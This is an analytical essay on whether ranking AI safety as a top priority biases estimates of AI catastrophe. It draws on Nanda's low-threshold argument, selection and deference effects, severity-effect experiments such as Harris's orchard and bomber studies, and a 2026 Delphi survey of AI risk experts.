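The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda (2022) gives a well-known version of the low-threshold argument in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”*. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Nanda argues that its main practical conclusions follow if, within his lifetime, AI has at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and biology has at least a 0.1% chance. He argues that introductions to the movement can therefore leave out the moral philosophy of future generations, which he has doubts about.

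This is close to the opposite of blending, since Nanda separates the factual claim from the moral one and asks people to argue about the facts. He also gives his own estimate, 10% to 20%, so nobody should mistake the 1% for his view. But a reader convinced that 1% is enough may think it matters little whether the figure is 2% or 20%.

Readers objected that an important problem isn't enough without a plan for reducing it, and that careless work could make things worse. Others pointed out that people who already work on factory farming or malaria also think their problem is important and neglected. Their choice of cause can depend on how likely they think extinction from AI is. If $100 billion would remove a tenth of that risk, and only the eight billion people alive today are counted, each expected life saved costs $12,500 at a credence of 1% and $1,250 at 10%. One reader estimated that preventing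 malaria saves a life for about $4,500. That falls between the two figures, so the choice depends on whether Nanda's minimum or his actual estimate is right.

A later reply concerned a ten-year pause in AI development. About 68 million people would die in each of those years, and if AI-driven medicine could have saved them all, the pause would lead to the deaths of 8.3% of the world's population. Someone who counts only people alive now should then accept a pause that halves the risk only if the risk is above about 17%, which is within Nanda's own range. Nanda agreed that a long pause would need a stronger argument than his essay gave, but added that most people also care about humanity's survival for its own sake, and that most safety work involves no such sacrifice.

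*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) is more explicit about stopping early. It estimates a 50% chance of catastrophe if superintelligent AI had arrived that year. It calls the figure very uncertain but says that the correct order of magnitude is enough for comparing risks, since they differ by several orders of magnitude. Such a rough estimate is enough when one risk is a thousand times another, but it can't rank two risks that differ by a factor of three.

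It is sometimes right to stop refining a probability estimate early. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models the danger during a rapid takeoff in AI capabilities, using a starting probability of catastrophe of 75% as well as lower values. If a pause always cuts the hazard by the same proportion, changing the starting probability alters the levels of risk but not how the policies compare. A low probability threshold can also lead to more inquiry. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive is enough to require urgent investigation.

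If early stopping is common, we would expect organisations to repeat old figures or bare thresholds for years while the evidence changes, and rarely to commission new estimates. Early stopping would keep low credences from rising as well as inflated ones from falling, so it can't explain an upward drift by itself.

### Money for one side of the question

A funder who ranks AI first will pay people to study how AI might go wrong. This research biases her estimate of the risk if she hears about the alarming results but not the reassuring ones, or forgets how hard the researchers looked for problems. If she reads every result and knows how the researchers looked for it, she shouldn't expect the research to raise her estimate on average, because if she did, she should already have raised it.

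Suppose she starts with a 5% credence that the danger is real and pays for 40 tests of whether AI systems behave dangerously. Each test has a 20% chance of an alarming result if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it is not. Four tests are alarming. Each of these doubles the odds that the danger is real, so if she hears only about those four, her odds rise 16-fold and her credence reaches about 46%. But the other 36 tests were reassuring, and each multiplies the odds by 8/9, so all 40 results together should lower her credence to about 1.2%. Even if researchers report the four alarming results accurately, leaving out the reassuring ones could make her credence almost forty times too high.

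Researchers' own choices can add to the problem. Linch Zhang, then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, wrote a 2021 essay on motivated reasoning (reasoning that favours the conclusions people want) in effective altruism. Zhang quotes a consultant who had analysed the cost-effectiveness of a start-up's medical device. Nobody had pressed for a good result, but when the consultant reread the analysis about ten years later, they saw small choices in the device's favour at almost every step, each reasonable enough to pass peer review. The effects of such choices compound when an estimate multiplies several probabilities. If six probabilities are each 10% too high, their product is 77% too high.

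Researchers have good reason to search hard for danger when deciding what to test, because a false alarm from a safety test does much less harm than a missed fault. Car crash tests likewise study crashes rather than ordinary journeys. Readers may still see both sides, since AI developers have a strong incentive to publish reassuring findings. But anyone who uses the results to estimate a probability also needs to know about the tests that found nothing.

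Zhang recommended paying outsiders to criticise the movement's organisations and check their estimates of their own impact. But almost all the organisations and researchers concerned depended on Open Philanthropy for money, and Zhang thought it unrealistic to expect independent criticism of Open Philanthropy.

If a one-sided search for danger is raising people's estimates of how likely it is, few published studies should report finding no danger. Critics who see every test should also give lower estimates than readers who see only the highlights.

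### Who joins and whom they believe

A field can become more worried than the general population because worried people are more likely to join it, even if no one in it becomes more worried. Zhang compares effective altruism with cryptocurrency start-ups, which make business sense mainly to people who expect the price of Bitcoin to rise more than fivefold. Even if each person's estimate is unbiased, the people who start such companies will be the optimists.

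Suppose 1,000 people estimate a risk, with a median of 1% and the same spread as in the earlier example. The roughly 160 people who put it above 3.2% decide to work on it, and their median estimate is about 5%. A survey of the field would then find a median about five times that of the original 1,000, though no one's estimate has changed.

This becomes feedback if newcomers treat the field's opinion as independent evidence. Suppose a student who puts the probability of the danger being real at 1% meets ten researchers who all consider it serious, and thinks each opinion is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. If the ten reached their views separately, she should double her odds ten times, which raises her probability to 91%. If they all got their view from one report, she should double her odds once, which raises it to 2%. If they have their jobs because they hold that view,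 she would learn almost nothing from their agreement, since she would have met ten worried researchers either way.

Deferring to experts is often sensible. In the discussion under *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, one commenter wanted to judge arguments and ignore who made them. Another answered that everyone's judgement of arguments is fallible, so a reasonable person should move some way towards the views of credible people who disagree. *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* argues that counts of worried experts have replaced rigorous evidence. Agreement among ten experts is good evidence if they examined the question separately, but we can't tell from the count whether they did. Some prominent people who worry about AI, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, made their names building it, so recruitment by safety funders doesn't explain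 their views.

Some people have reported that others defer, but the evidence is limited. Nanda has written that many people who end up calling themselves longtermists still have doubts and are deferring to what they think is the movement's consensus. Another organiser had met nobody who deferred on the philosophy, but had often heard people say they were unsure about the factual claims. Nanda also admits that social proof helps keep him motivated, though this concerns his motivation rather than his credence. Open Philanthropy has worried about creating an echo chamber.

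Zhang looked for signs of motivated reasoning in the movement's published work and found that careful re-examination usually made projects look less effective. For example, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy asked people about career changes that 80,000 Hours had counted among its biggest successes, and some gave 80,000 Hours a much smaller role than it had claimed. Zhang claims only that such cases are consistent with widespread motivated reasoning. They are equally consistent with the optimizer's curse, in which impressive estimates tend to shrink on re-examination even if nobody wanted them to be high. Zhang also found few cost-effectiveness analyses of work on the long-term future, so the essay provides little evidence about credences in an AI catastrophe.

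A survey that follows people over time should distinguish recruitment from deference. Under recruitment, people arrive worried and stay about as worried, whereas under deference they arrive with varied credences that move towards those of their colleagues. Surveys could also ask people for two estimates, one based on their own assessment of the arguments and one that takes other people's opinions into account. If the second estimates are much more tightly clustered than the first, people are deferring.

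### Reasons for a credence to fall

A high ranking can also lower the probability people assign to a risk. It may attract money for research that rules out the worst possibilities, or for safeguards that make them less likely. By one reading of data from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the chance of its worst warming scenario fell from 11% in 2015 to less than 1% some years later. Solar power had improved, and climatologists had ruled out some of the most extreme ways the climate might respond to carbon.

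Other pressures affect what people are willing to say. A company that sells AI has a commercial reason to call it safe, since customers and regulators may react badly to a high estimate of the danger. It may also have a reason to exaggerate the danger, because a technology that could end the world sounds powerful. Researchers may fear that a high figure will make them look like cranks or start a panic. One described giving uncharacteristically low probabilities for the arrival of transformative AI in two conversations with people likely to find high figures off-putting, and noticing this afterwards. If such caution is widespread, anonymous figures should be higher than signed ones, but several anonymous surveys have produced fairly low figures.

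High stakes can also lower the probability that people state. An advocate who believes the risk is 15% but needs only 1% to make the case has little reason to defend the higher number to a sceptical audience. Nanda gives both numbers, but someone who gives only the lower one will seem less worried than they are.

### What each route predicts

| Route | Effect on the credence | What we should observe if it operates |
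|---|---|---|
| Selection of overestimates | The top-ranked risk starts with too high a figure | Fresh, independent estimates are lower, especially where the evidence is weakest |
| Inquiry that stops early | The figure stays where it was, whether high or low | Organisations repeat old figures or thresholds while the evidence changes |
| One-sided search | The figure rises as alarming studies accumulate | Few studies report finding no danger, and people who see every test give lower figures |
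| Recruitment | The field's average rises, but individuals do not change | Newcomers are already worried, and people who decline to join are less so |
| Deference | Newcomers move towards their colleagues | Credences converge after people join, without new evidence |
| Reassuring research or better safeguards | The figure falls for good reason | People who lower their estimates cite particular findings or safeguards |
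| Motives to play risk down | People state less than they believe | Anonymous figures are higher than signed ones |

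## Experiments on stakes and probability judgements

Psychologists have tested for the severity effect, in which people judge an event more likely because it would be worse. This is the most direct way values could change beliefs about risk. If the effect were strong and general, people asked for the chance of human extinction would tend to overestimate it, and publishing credence and stakes in separate columns would not remove the error.

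### Why people might shade their estimates

*From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (Weber, 1994) gave the usual explanation of the effect, to account for a pattern in how people interpret phrases such as "slight chance". Weber and Denis Hilton had asked people what probability a doctor means by such phrases. Most people gave a higher probability for a slight chance of stomach trouble than for a slight chance of skin cancer, because stomach trouble is more common. But people who thought themselves equally prone to both gave the higher probability for skin cancer.

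Weber's explanation is that one of the two possible errors is more harmful than the other. Someone who underestimates the risk of skin cancer may skip check-ups and die, while someone who overestimates it has a few unnecessary appointments and is then relieved. People start from a best guess and imagine other values the risk might have. Weber suggests that fear makes them imagine more values above the guess than below it, which raises the final estimate. A careful reasoner could account for the same difference in harm by following the threshold rule and acting at a lower probability, without raising the estimate.

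She connects this to a model that Birnbaum and Stegner fitted to judgements of used-car prices in 1979. Suppose a mechanic values an old Volvo at $2,300 and an uncle values it at $1,800, and you trust the mechanic more, giving the two figures weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The weighted average is $2,150. A buyer worries about paying too much and a seller about getting too little, so each moves the estimate by some fraction of the $500 gap, here a quarter:

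buyer's estimate = $2,150 − 0.25 × $500 = $2,025

seller's estimate = $2,150 + 0.25 × $500 = $2,275

Both were trying to state the car's true value. If people treat forecasts of disaster the way the seller treats prices, the bias should be largest where forecasters disagree most. If the higher forecast gets 75% of the weight, forecasts of 5% and 7% would produce an estimate of 6.5% instead of 6%, and forecasts of 2% and 10% would produce 8% instead of 6%. Forecasts of AI catastrophe differ far more than that.

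Weber's account is testable because it predicts no bias when overestimating and underestimating are equally harmful, and a bias toward underestimating when overestimating is more harmful.

### The orchard and the bomber

Real events are poorly suited to such a test because terrible events are usually rarer than mildly bad ones and get more news coverage. Harris (2009), in *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, therefore used invented stories and let every participant see the true probability.

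In the first experiment, adults recruited online saw a picture of an orchard made of 2,236 coloured cells, each representing an apple tree. There were too many trees to count in the time people took, so they had to estimate the chance that a farmer's daughter would get a bad apple if she picked from a tree at random. One group read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous and the other that they were sour. Both groups saw the same three pictures, in which bad trees made up under 5%, half and over 90% of the orchard.

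The group with poisonous apples gave higher estimates. Harris repeated the experiment twice, the second time with new colours and proportions, and got the same result. He then tried a different story, in which a plane running out of fuel has to drop its bomb somewhere inside a circle on a map. The bomb would either fall harmlessly in a river or explode on land, which was a crowded city for one group and empty fields for the other. In this experiment, severity did not affect the estimates.

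| Story | People analysed | What differed between groups | Effect on estimates (partial eta squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchard | 73 | Poisonous or sour apples | Higher for poisonous (0.09) |
| Orchard, repeated | 100 | Poisonous or sour apples | Higher for poisonous (0.04) |
| Orchard, new pictures | 227 | Poisonous or sour apples | Higher for poisonous (0.02) |
| Bomber | 61 | City or empty fields | None (0.001) |
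| Bomber, with a grid on the map | 110 | City or empty fields | None (0.004) |
| Orchard, poisonous apples only | 192 | Whether the farmer could still act | Higher if he could (0.03) |
| Falling aircraft debris | 205 | Town or wasteland, and whether the site was still undecided | Highest for a town with the site undecided |

In these experiments, partial eta squared is the share of the variation between people's average estimates that the story accounts for. The effects are small. Harris's test statistics imply that making the apples poisonous raised estimates by about five percentage points in the first experiment and about three in each repetition.

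Harris suspected that the two stories differed in whether anyone could control the outcome, since the farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard but the bomb would fall whatever anyone estimated. In the sixth experiment, which tested this, every participant read about poisonous apples. One group read that the farmer had tried everything and could do nothing more. The other read that he was considering an electric fence, which might itself hurt the girl, and wanted the estimate to help him decide. The second group gave higher estimates, except for the picture in which nearly all the trees were poisonous. The first group's estimates were about the same as those for sour apples in the earlier experiments.

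The last experiment varied both severity and control. Participants estimated the chance that debris from Royal Air Force training flights would fall on an area that was either a densely populated town or wasteland. Severity raised estimates when the air force was still choosing a site and had no detectable effect when only one site was available, but the difference between these two effects was not statistically significant. A test for the exact pattern Harris had predicted, with one group high and the other three level, supported his prediction. However, that test is easier to pass because any overall effect of severity or control also counts towards it.

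So I think control probably plays a role, but this is unproven. The sixth experiment had no group with sour apples, and people might give a higher figure for any bad event, mild or severe, when someone is about to rely on it. *Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009), the journal article based on this work, includes five of the seven experiments and leaves out the two in which the bomber story had no effect.

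These experiments also can't show whether severity changed what people believed or only what they reported. The difference matters because feedback requires a change in belief. A funder who believes a probability is 3% but reports 5% to be safe has misled readers, but its belief hasn't changed. Harris thinks beliefs probably do change, and cites a 1999 bargaining experiment by Bottom and Paese. Buyers and sellers of a used truck estimated the other side's limit, and their estimates were too optimistic even though their opponents would not see them. When the opponents later revealed their real limits, some participants kept to their own estimates and decided the opponents were lying.

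### Why control matters for funders

The ranking method nearly guarantees that funders meet the control condition, because a problem that nobody can affect has no tractability and drops out. Each risk near the top is one that somebody expects to reduce, and the funder wants to know its probability to make a decision. If Weber is right, people should overestimate such risks relative to equally terrible events that nobody can prevent, such as the explosion of a nearby star.

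However, an estimate that is too high from the start is not an example of feedback. A ranking could raise a credence through the severity effect only by changing how bad the outcome seems or how much control people think they have. It could easily change their sense of control. A foundation that puts AI safety first and becomes one of the field's largest donors has more influence over the outcome than before, and an underestimate would now have worse consequences.

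Some laboratory evidence supports this. De Moliere (2015), in *Interdependence of utility and probability estimates*, found across four experiments that only people with social power gave higher probabilities to negative events. She also varied whether the event was controllable, and concluded that the difference arose because some errors had worse consequences than others. A large grants budget may not affect people in the same way as power created in a laboratory, but if it does, funders' credences in negative events should rise as their influence grows, even in years with little new evidence.

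The same account does not easily explain the highest estimates of AI risk. Many people who give them think that advanced AI will be extremely hard to control and that more research may not help much. They are closer to the farmer who can do nothing, so the severity effect should be weak in them. The effect should be more likely to inflate the estimates of people who think the risk is moderate and the research is promising.

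### Verbal probabilities and weather warnings

Funders often read that a disaster is "unlikely" or "possible" and have to turn the word into a number. In 2011, Adam Harris and Adam Corner tested whether an event's severity affects this step by varying the severity while keeping the event the same. Participants read that a rise in sea level around an island was unlikely, perhaps very unlikely. They took the phrase to mean a higher probability when the rise would make the island disappear than when high cliffs protected the island.

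Earlier results had been mixed, and Harris thinks differences in control explain why. In Weber and Hilton's research, severity reliably raised the probabilities people gave only for a set of four medical scenarios. These were the only ones in which the patient had a decision to make, such as whether to have a flu injection that could have life-threatening side effects. Severity had no reliable effect in scenarios where a doctor predicted an illness.

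Politeness is another possible explanation. A doctor who says that a patient will "possibly" develop a serious disease may be softening bad news, and a patient who realises this will reasonably assume a higher probability than the word usually conveys. A funder who reads "possible" in a cautious report about extinction might do the same, which is another reason for the report to give a number.

Professional weather forecasters show a severity effect when they translate numbers into words. In one experiment, 213 weather professionals in Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Vietnam read that heavy rain had, for instance, a 60–80% chance of causing a given kind of damage. They then placed a warning on a grid with four levels of likelihood and four of severity. Although the grid let them rate severity separately, they chose higher likelihood levels for severe damage than for minor damage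 with the same stated probability. Partial eta squared was 0.17, larger than in any of the orchard experiments, though differences in design make the figures hard to compare.

The result was clear in Indonesia and Vietnam but absent in Malaysia and the Philippines, whereas a pilot with 150 people had found it in the Philippines and not in Indonesia. The Philippine forecasters in the larger experiment had mistakenly been sent the research questions in their recruitment email. Experience with this kind of warning made no difference. Most of the forecasters also seemed unaware that they were raising the likelihood level for severe damage. When asked to choose between two strategies, only 17% to 32% in each country picked the one that does this.

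In some scenarios, the forecasters warned about the same storm twice, three days ahead and one day ahead. In Indonesia and Vietnam, they gave the second warning a higher likelihood if the first had concerned severe rather than minor damage, although the second forecast was otherwise the same. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to feedback, since the severity of the first warning affected a later judgement. But the forecasters may have reasonably thought that the first forecast was still informative. The effect was also absent in the other two countries and not significant overall.

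Later the forecasters read warnings on the same grid and converted them back into percentages. They gave higher percentages for severe damage, so they did not correct for their own earlier exaggeration. Such errors could accumulate in AI policy, where a researcher turns an estimate into words, an adviser summarises them and a funder turns the summary back into a number. The experiment does not show that severity changed what the forecasters believed, because they were given the probability.

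### Excitement and dread

A rival account would be more troubling for anyone ranking existential risks, because it does not depend on control. In *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, Vosgerau (2010) proposed that having a stake in an outcome is arousing, and that people mistake this arousal for a sign that the outcome is likely. Both good and bad outcomes should then seem more likely than neutral ones. He reported four supporting studies, the last with football fans. If he were right, the high stakes of advanced AI would inflate forecasts of both catastrophe and utopia.

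Other researchers have not been able to reproduce Vosgerau's finding. De Moliere failed to do so in four experiments, and measurements of sweat on the skin, a standard sign of arousal, did not support the theory either. She and Harris published failed replications in 2016. FORRT's *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, an entry in a public replication record, lists that paper as the only attempt to repeat Vosgerau's work and quotes its conclusion that the combined data favour no effect. Harris had also run four experiments on good outcomes for his thesis, using pictures like the orchard, and participants judged desirable events no more likely than neutral ones. Arousal is therefore a poor reason to distrust a forecast of AI risk.

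Dread can also make people underestimate a danger. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2022), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, ran four preregistered experiments with 1,116 people in total. Participants saw one of two types of pattern on a screen and could earn a bonus for correctly saying which it was. When one of the types appeared, there was a one in three chance of a mild electric shock within eight seconds or, in three of the experiments, of losing money. The answer didn't affect the shock or the loss, so the best strategy was to be accurate. Yet people were worse at recognising a pattern when it carried the threat.

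This wishful thinking was stronger when the patterns were hard to tell apart. In the first three experiments, paying people more for accuracy, in some cases 200 times more, made them try harder but did not make them more accurate or less wishful. In the fourth, people could find the right answer by laborious counting. About 40% of them counted more when the bonus was larger, and they became both more accurate and less wishful. Differences between individuals were stable, and some people consistently leaned towards the threat.

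Harris found no effect of severity on probability estimates when the outcome was uncontrollable, while Engelmann and colleagues found that an uncontrollable threat lowered people's estimates. One difference is that Engelmann's participants faced a real shock or loss, while Harris's read about a fictional farmer or pilot. People may exaggerate dangers they can act on and play down dangers they can only wait for, but this is a guess, because none of these experiments varied control over a real threat. If it is right, funders may overestimate the risk from AI, and people with no influence over AI may underestimate it. We could not tell from a gap between their estimates which group was biased.

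### Judged risk and judged benefit

People's beliefs about how dangerous a technology is also depend on how useful they think it is. They tend to treat risk and benefit as opposites, though the two could be unrelated, or rise together, since few people would bother with a technology that is dangerous and useless. In 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues asked people to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, gave them a short text about only one of the two, and asked again. People who read that the benefits were high lowered their ratings of the risk, and people who read that the risk was high lowered their ratings of the benefits. The effect was large, with a correlation of −0.74, though the confidence interval ran from −0.92 to −0.30.

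They attributed this to the affect heuristic, in which people answer both questions from an overall good or bad feeling about the technology. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with the same texts and 1,552 people, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. The overall result held, except that telling people a technology had few benefits did not make them think it riskier. Information about risks also seemed to have more influence than information about benefits.

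This replication supports the link but does not show that feelings cause it. As Efendic and colleagues point out, neither the original experiment nor theirs tested whether the text changed the second rating by changing people's feelings. People might instead reason, for example, that a government would not allow a useful technology to stay in use if it were very dangerous.

The ratings also combine likelihood with severity. Participants rated how "risky" they considered each technology from 1 to 10, and someone who gives nuclear power an 8 may think accidents are likely, or rare but terrible. If a person gives a lower rating after reading about benefits, their credence in an accident may have fallen, or they may instead consider accidents less harmful or more worth tolerating, neither of which is a change in credence.

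For AI, the link could push estimates either way. Someone who uses AI every day and finds it helpful may underrate the danger, while someone who reads mainly about the danger may underrate the benefits. Underrating the benefits would hardly affect a grant for safety research, but it could matter a great deal in a decision about pausing AI development, because losing those benefits is the main drawback of a pause.

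### Moral judgement and factual belief

The charge against AI safety rankings concerns moral views in particular. The clearest evidence that moral views can change factual beliefs comes from research on capital punishment. In a 2013 study, Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto had people read essays arguing that the death penalty is right or wrong in itself. The essays contained no information about its consequences, such as whether it deters murder, but readers still changed their beliefs about its good and bad effects to fit the moral argument.

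Liu and Ditto found a similar pattern in hypothetical dilemmas in which killing one person would save several others. The more wrong people thought the act was in itself, the less likely they thought it was to produce the promised benefit. This is only a correlation, and someone might reasonably object to a killing because they doubt it would save anyone. The essay experiment is better evidence because the researchers decided who read which argument.

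This resembles what Douglas calls the direct role of values, in which people use a value as a reason to believe a claim. In AI, someone might become convinced that companies have no right to gamble with humanity's future, and then raise their estimate of the chance that the gamble will fail. People who admire the companies could lower theirs in the same way. But Liu and Ditto studied judgements that an act is wrong, whereas an importance score depends on how bad an outcome would be. Many people rank AI safety first without thinking that anyone has acted immorally, and we can learn little about them from the essay experiment.

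### Asking for predictions and asking for probabilities

The wording of a question also affects how biased the answers are. In *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, Park, Windschitl and colleagues led people to prefer one side in a basketball game or an endurance race and showed them most of a close contest. They then asked some people which side would win and others which side was more likely to win. These questions ought to get the same answer, and both offered only two options, but people picked their favourite more often when asked which side would win. In one of the race experiments, the difference came from people whose favourite was the less likely winner.

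Park and colleagues think people may take a request for a prediction as a request for a hunch. In a separate test, they asked 101 people to imagine a colleague's question about a football match, and people associated hunches more with predictions than with likelihood judgements. Experts can be inconsistent in the same way. In research that Park and colleagues cite, many petroleum specialists predicted that a well would succeed after giving it less than a 30% chance.

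These biases favour the outcome people want, so they would make most people's forecasts about AI too hopeful. They are also a reason to give a funder's stated probability more weight than a remark that AI "will" or "won't" end in disaster. The wording of surveys about AI raises similar problems.

### From short tasks to forecasts of extinction

The severity effect seems real, but its size for an event like human extinction is unknown. Participants in the orchard experiments answered in steps of five percentage points, so nobody could answer 1% or 0.1%. The rarest event Harris showed them had a probability just under 5%, and even the people judging sour apples estimated it at 13% on average. This overestimate was larger than the effect of severity.

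How much severity changes the importance score also depends on whether its effect on probability estimates shrinks as the probabilities get smaller. If severity always adds three percentage points, it raises an estimate of 1% to 4% and quadruples the score. If it always raises estimates by the same proportion, and moves 50% to 53%, it raises 1% only to 1.06% and barely changes the score. Most of the orchard results fit the first pattern better, since the increase was about as large for small probabilities as for large ones, but extending that pattern to events a hundred times rarer would be a guess.

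Specialists differ from these participants in ways that could make the bias larger or smaller. Most of the people in Harris's experiments spent two or three minutes on a fictional problem and had nothing to gain or lose. An AI forecaster may spend weeks on an estimate, divide it into steps and defend each step to critics, all of which should reduce the bias. But the evidence about an unprecedented catastrophe is highly ambiguous, and she has nothing like the picture of the orchard to work from. In the shock and loss experiments, wishful thinking grew as the evidence became more ambiguous, and extra effort helped only when people could work out the answer by counting. Weber's account also implies that people shade their estimates more when there is more uncertainty.

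The results for weather forecasters are the best reason to think that expertise gives little protection. Older findings about specialists are harder to interpret. Radiographers, for instance, overestimated the chance that a lump was a malignant tumour rather than a harmless cyst. Harris explains this result by noting that malignant tumours are rarer than harmless cysts, and people tend to overestimate the chance of rare events of every kind. Human extinction is both rare and terrible, so if forecasters do overestimate its probability, the reason may be its rarity rather than its badness.

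Severity alone can't easily explain why forecasters disagree. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and superforecasters differed by about 2.6 percentage points on the probability of extinction from AI, close to the size of the severity effect in the orchard experiment. Both groups were judging the same outcome, though, so its severity should have raised both estimates. Severity could explain the gap only if the experts thought extinction was worse than the superforecasters did, or thought more depended on their answer.

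None of these experiments involved scoring problems for importance, neglectedness and tractability, and nobody appears to have published one that did, though it would not be hard to design. A researcher could recruit grantmakers and career advisers, and ask half of them for their credence in an AI catastrophe before they ranked a list of problems and the other half afterwards. If the order made as much difference as severity did in the third orchard experiment, the researcher would need about 380 people for an 80% chance of detecting it, or about 80 if it made as much difference as severity did in the first. Even the larger sample seems possible in a field of a few thousand. However, the experiment would detect only effects that appear within an hour or so of ranking. Testing for effects over five years would require randomly assigning priorities to foundations, which no experimenter can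 do.

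## Expert surveys and forecasts of AI risk

Nobody has tried that experiment on grantmakers, but researchers have asked thousands of specialists how likely they think various AI harms are. If prioritizing a risk makes people think it more likely, the effect should appear somewhere in the specialists' answers. But those answers also depend heavily on whom the researchers ask, how they word the question and what they count as a catastrophe.

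### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026 by a team from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The team asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 qualified to rate the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 to rate environmental harm.

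For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. They did this first for "business as usual", in which companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, and then for a world in which companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. MIT FutureTech has published the exact question.

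Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic efforts, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told Burnham that the results show what experts think deserves attention now, not what will definitely happen.

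Spreading points over levels of harm lets experts judge the chance of each level separately, which a single rating would not. The study also numbers the levels from 1 to 5 and averages each set of answers into a mean severity score, which loses some of that detail. Three risks tie at 3.49: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competition between AI developers. Yet the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe and competition only 16.6%. The table shows how risks with the same mean score can have different chances of catastrophe. Its last two columns are the study's figures, and the other figures are invented to fit them.

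| Risk | Negligible (1) | Minor (2) | Substantial (3) | Severe (4) | Catastrophic (5) | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 2.5% | 19% | 27% | 30% | 21.5% | 3.49 |
| Competition | 3% | 14.2% | 30.2% | 36% | 16.6% | 3.49 |

The mean treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no larger than the step from minor to substantial, but in deaths it is far larger. "Substantial" harm means 1 to 99 deaths, "severe" means up to a million and "catastrophic" means more than a million. If typical cases at those levels killed 10, 10,000 and a million people, the first row would imply about 218,000 expected deaths and the second about 170,000. The mean of 3.49 does not show this gap, though the confidence intervals for 21.5% and 16.6% overlap, so the true gap may be smaller.

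The top level has no upper limit, which matters more to anyone worried about extinction. The experts did not have to say how much of their 21.5% probability of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities was extinction. If one in a hundred of those catastrophes killed all eight billion people, that alone would add 17 million expected deaths, about eighty times as many as the catastrophic level contributed above.

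Averages also don't show how far people disagree. A mean of 21.5% could come from a group in which everyone says roughly 20%, or from one in which four-fifths say 5% and the rest say 87.5%. The researchers report that experts disagreed sharply about how many points to give the catastrophic level. The data are public, so others can examine the spread of answers.

The researchers warn against combining the 18 risks into one overall probability, because they never asked for a joint probability and the risks overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, for instance, could belong under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. Treating the risks as independent, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, would give an 85% chance of at least one, but this calculation ignores the overlap.

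It is also unclear how much AI adds to the risks. Commenting on Slattery's *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a forum post announcing the results, Vasco Grilo wondered how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes and not just AI. If they hardly changed, he suggested, perhaps AI had not increased the risks and had only become associated with them because people now use it for nearly everything. One of the experts similarly asked whether to count all the harm from a biased medical formula or only the harm beyond what the most likely alternative would cause. Readers cannot answer either question from the published probabilities.

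### What the experts had to count as a catastrophe

The scale covers ten kinds of harm, and experts had to use the highest level that any of them reached. So a catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, the global collapse of democracy, or a total surveillance state. The 12.8% chance of catastrophe that experts gave to false information is therefore the chance that it causes at least one harm at that level, not just the chance that it kills more than a million people.

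Treating a million deaths as equivalent to a $100 billion loss implies a rate of $100,000 per death. The threshold in the 2025 research priorities survey implied $100 million per death, a thousand times as much. At the roughly $10 million per life that US policymakers use, a million deaths would be equivalent to a $10 trillion loss. The choice of rate affects the probability a respondent reports, even though the rate is not itself a forecast. If the threshold is a million deaths or a $100 billion loss, someone who expects a 1% chance of the deaths and a 20% chance of the loss from AI has to report at least 20%, and a reader who pictures mass death will think she is far more alarmed than she is.

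When the researchers tested the scale, they raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. Under the old threshold, an expert who knew this would have had to call a catastrophe from those risks nearly certain. The change left a gap in the scale, since "severe" stops at $10 billion and a $50 billion loss fits no category. One expert thought it would be extremely difficult to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. That cost falls in the gap when counted over one year, but reaches the threshold for a catastrophe when counted over five.

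The researchers acknowledge that permanent authoritarian rule might belong at the same level as more than 100 million deaths, not one million, and that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the 10% threshold. They still considered a common scale necessary. Without one, the experts would have been answering 24 different questions.

The scale has no column for harm to AI systems, although AI welfare is one of the 24 risks. The instructions told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate, which several found difficult. The team left AI welfare out of its main charts and cautions that low ratings do not mean the experts thought it unimportant. One expert saw a more than 99.999% chance that the risk amounts to nothing, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, their total suffering might exceed all the suffering in the history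 of factory farming by many orders of magnitude. On a scale from 1 to 5, that view translates to a rating of almost exactly 1. A funder who multiplied the small remaining probability by those stakes might still put AI welfare first.

The scale also has no column for animals. It therefore gives some beings no moral weight before any expert has answered, and experts who disagree can say so only in the comments.

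### How closely concern follows probability

The study also asked all the experts to pick the three risks that most concerned them. If everyone picked three at random, each risk would get 12.5%. Three risks are in the top five both for concern and for severity:

| Risk | Experts naming it among their top three concerns | Mean chance of catastrophe under business as usual |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | 21.0% |
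| Concentration of power | 23.5% | 18.0% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | 21.5% |

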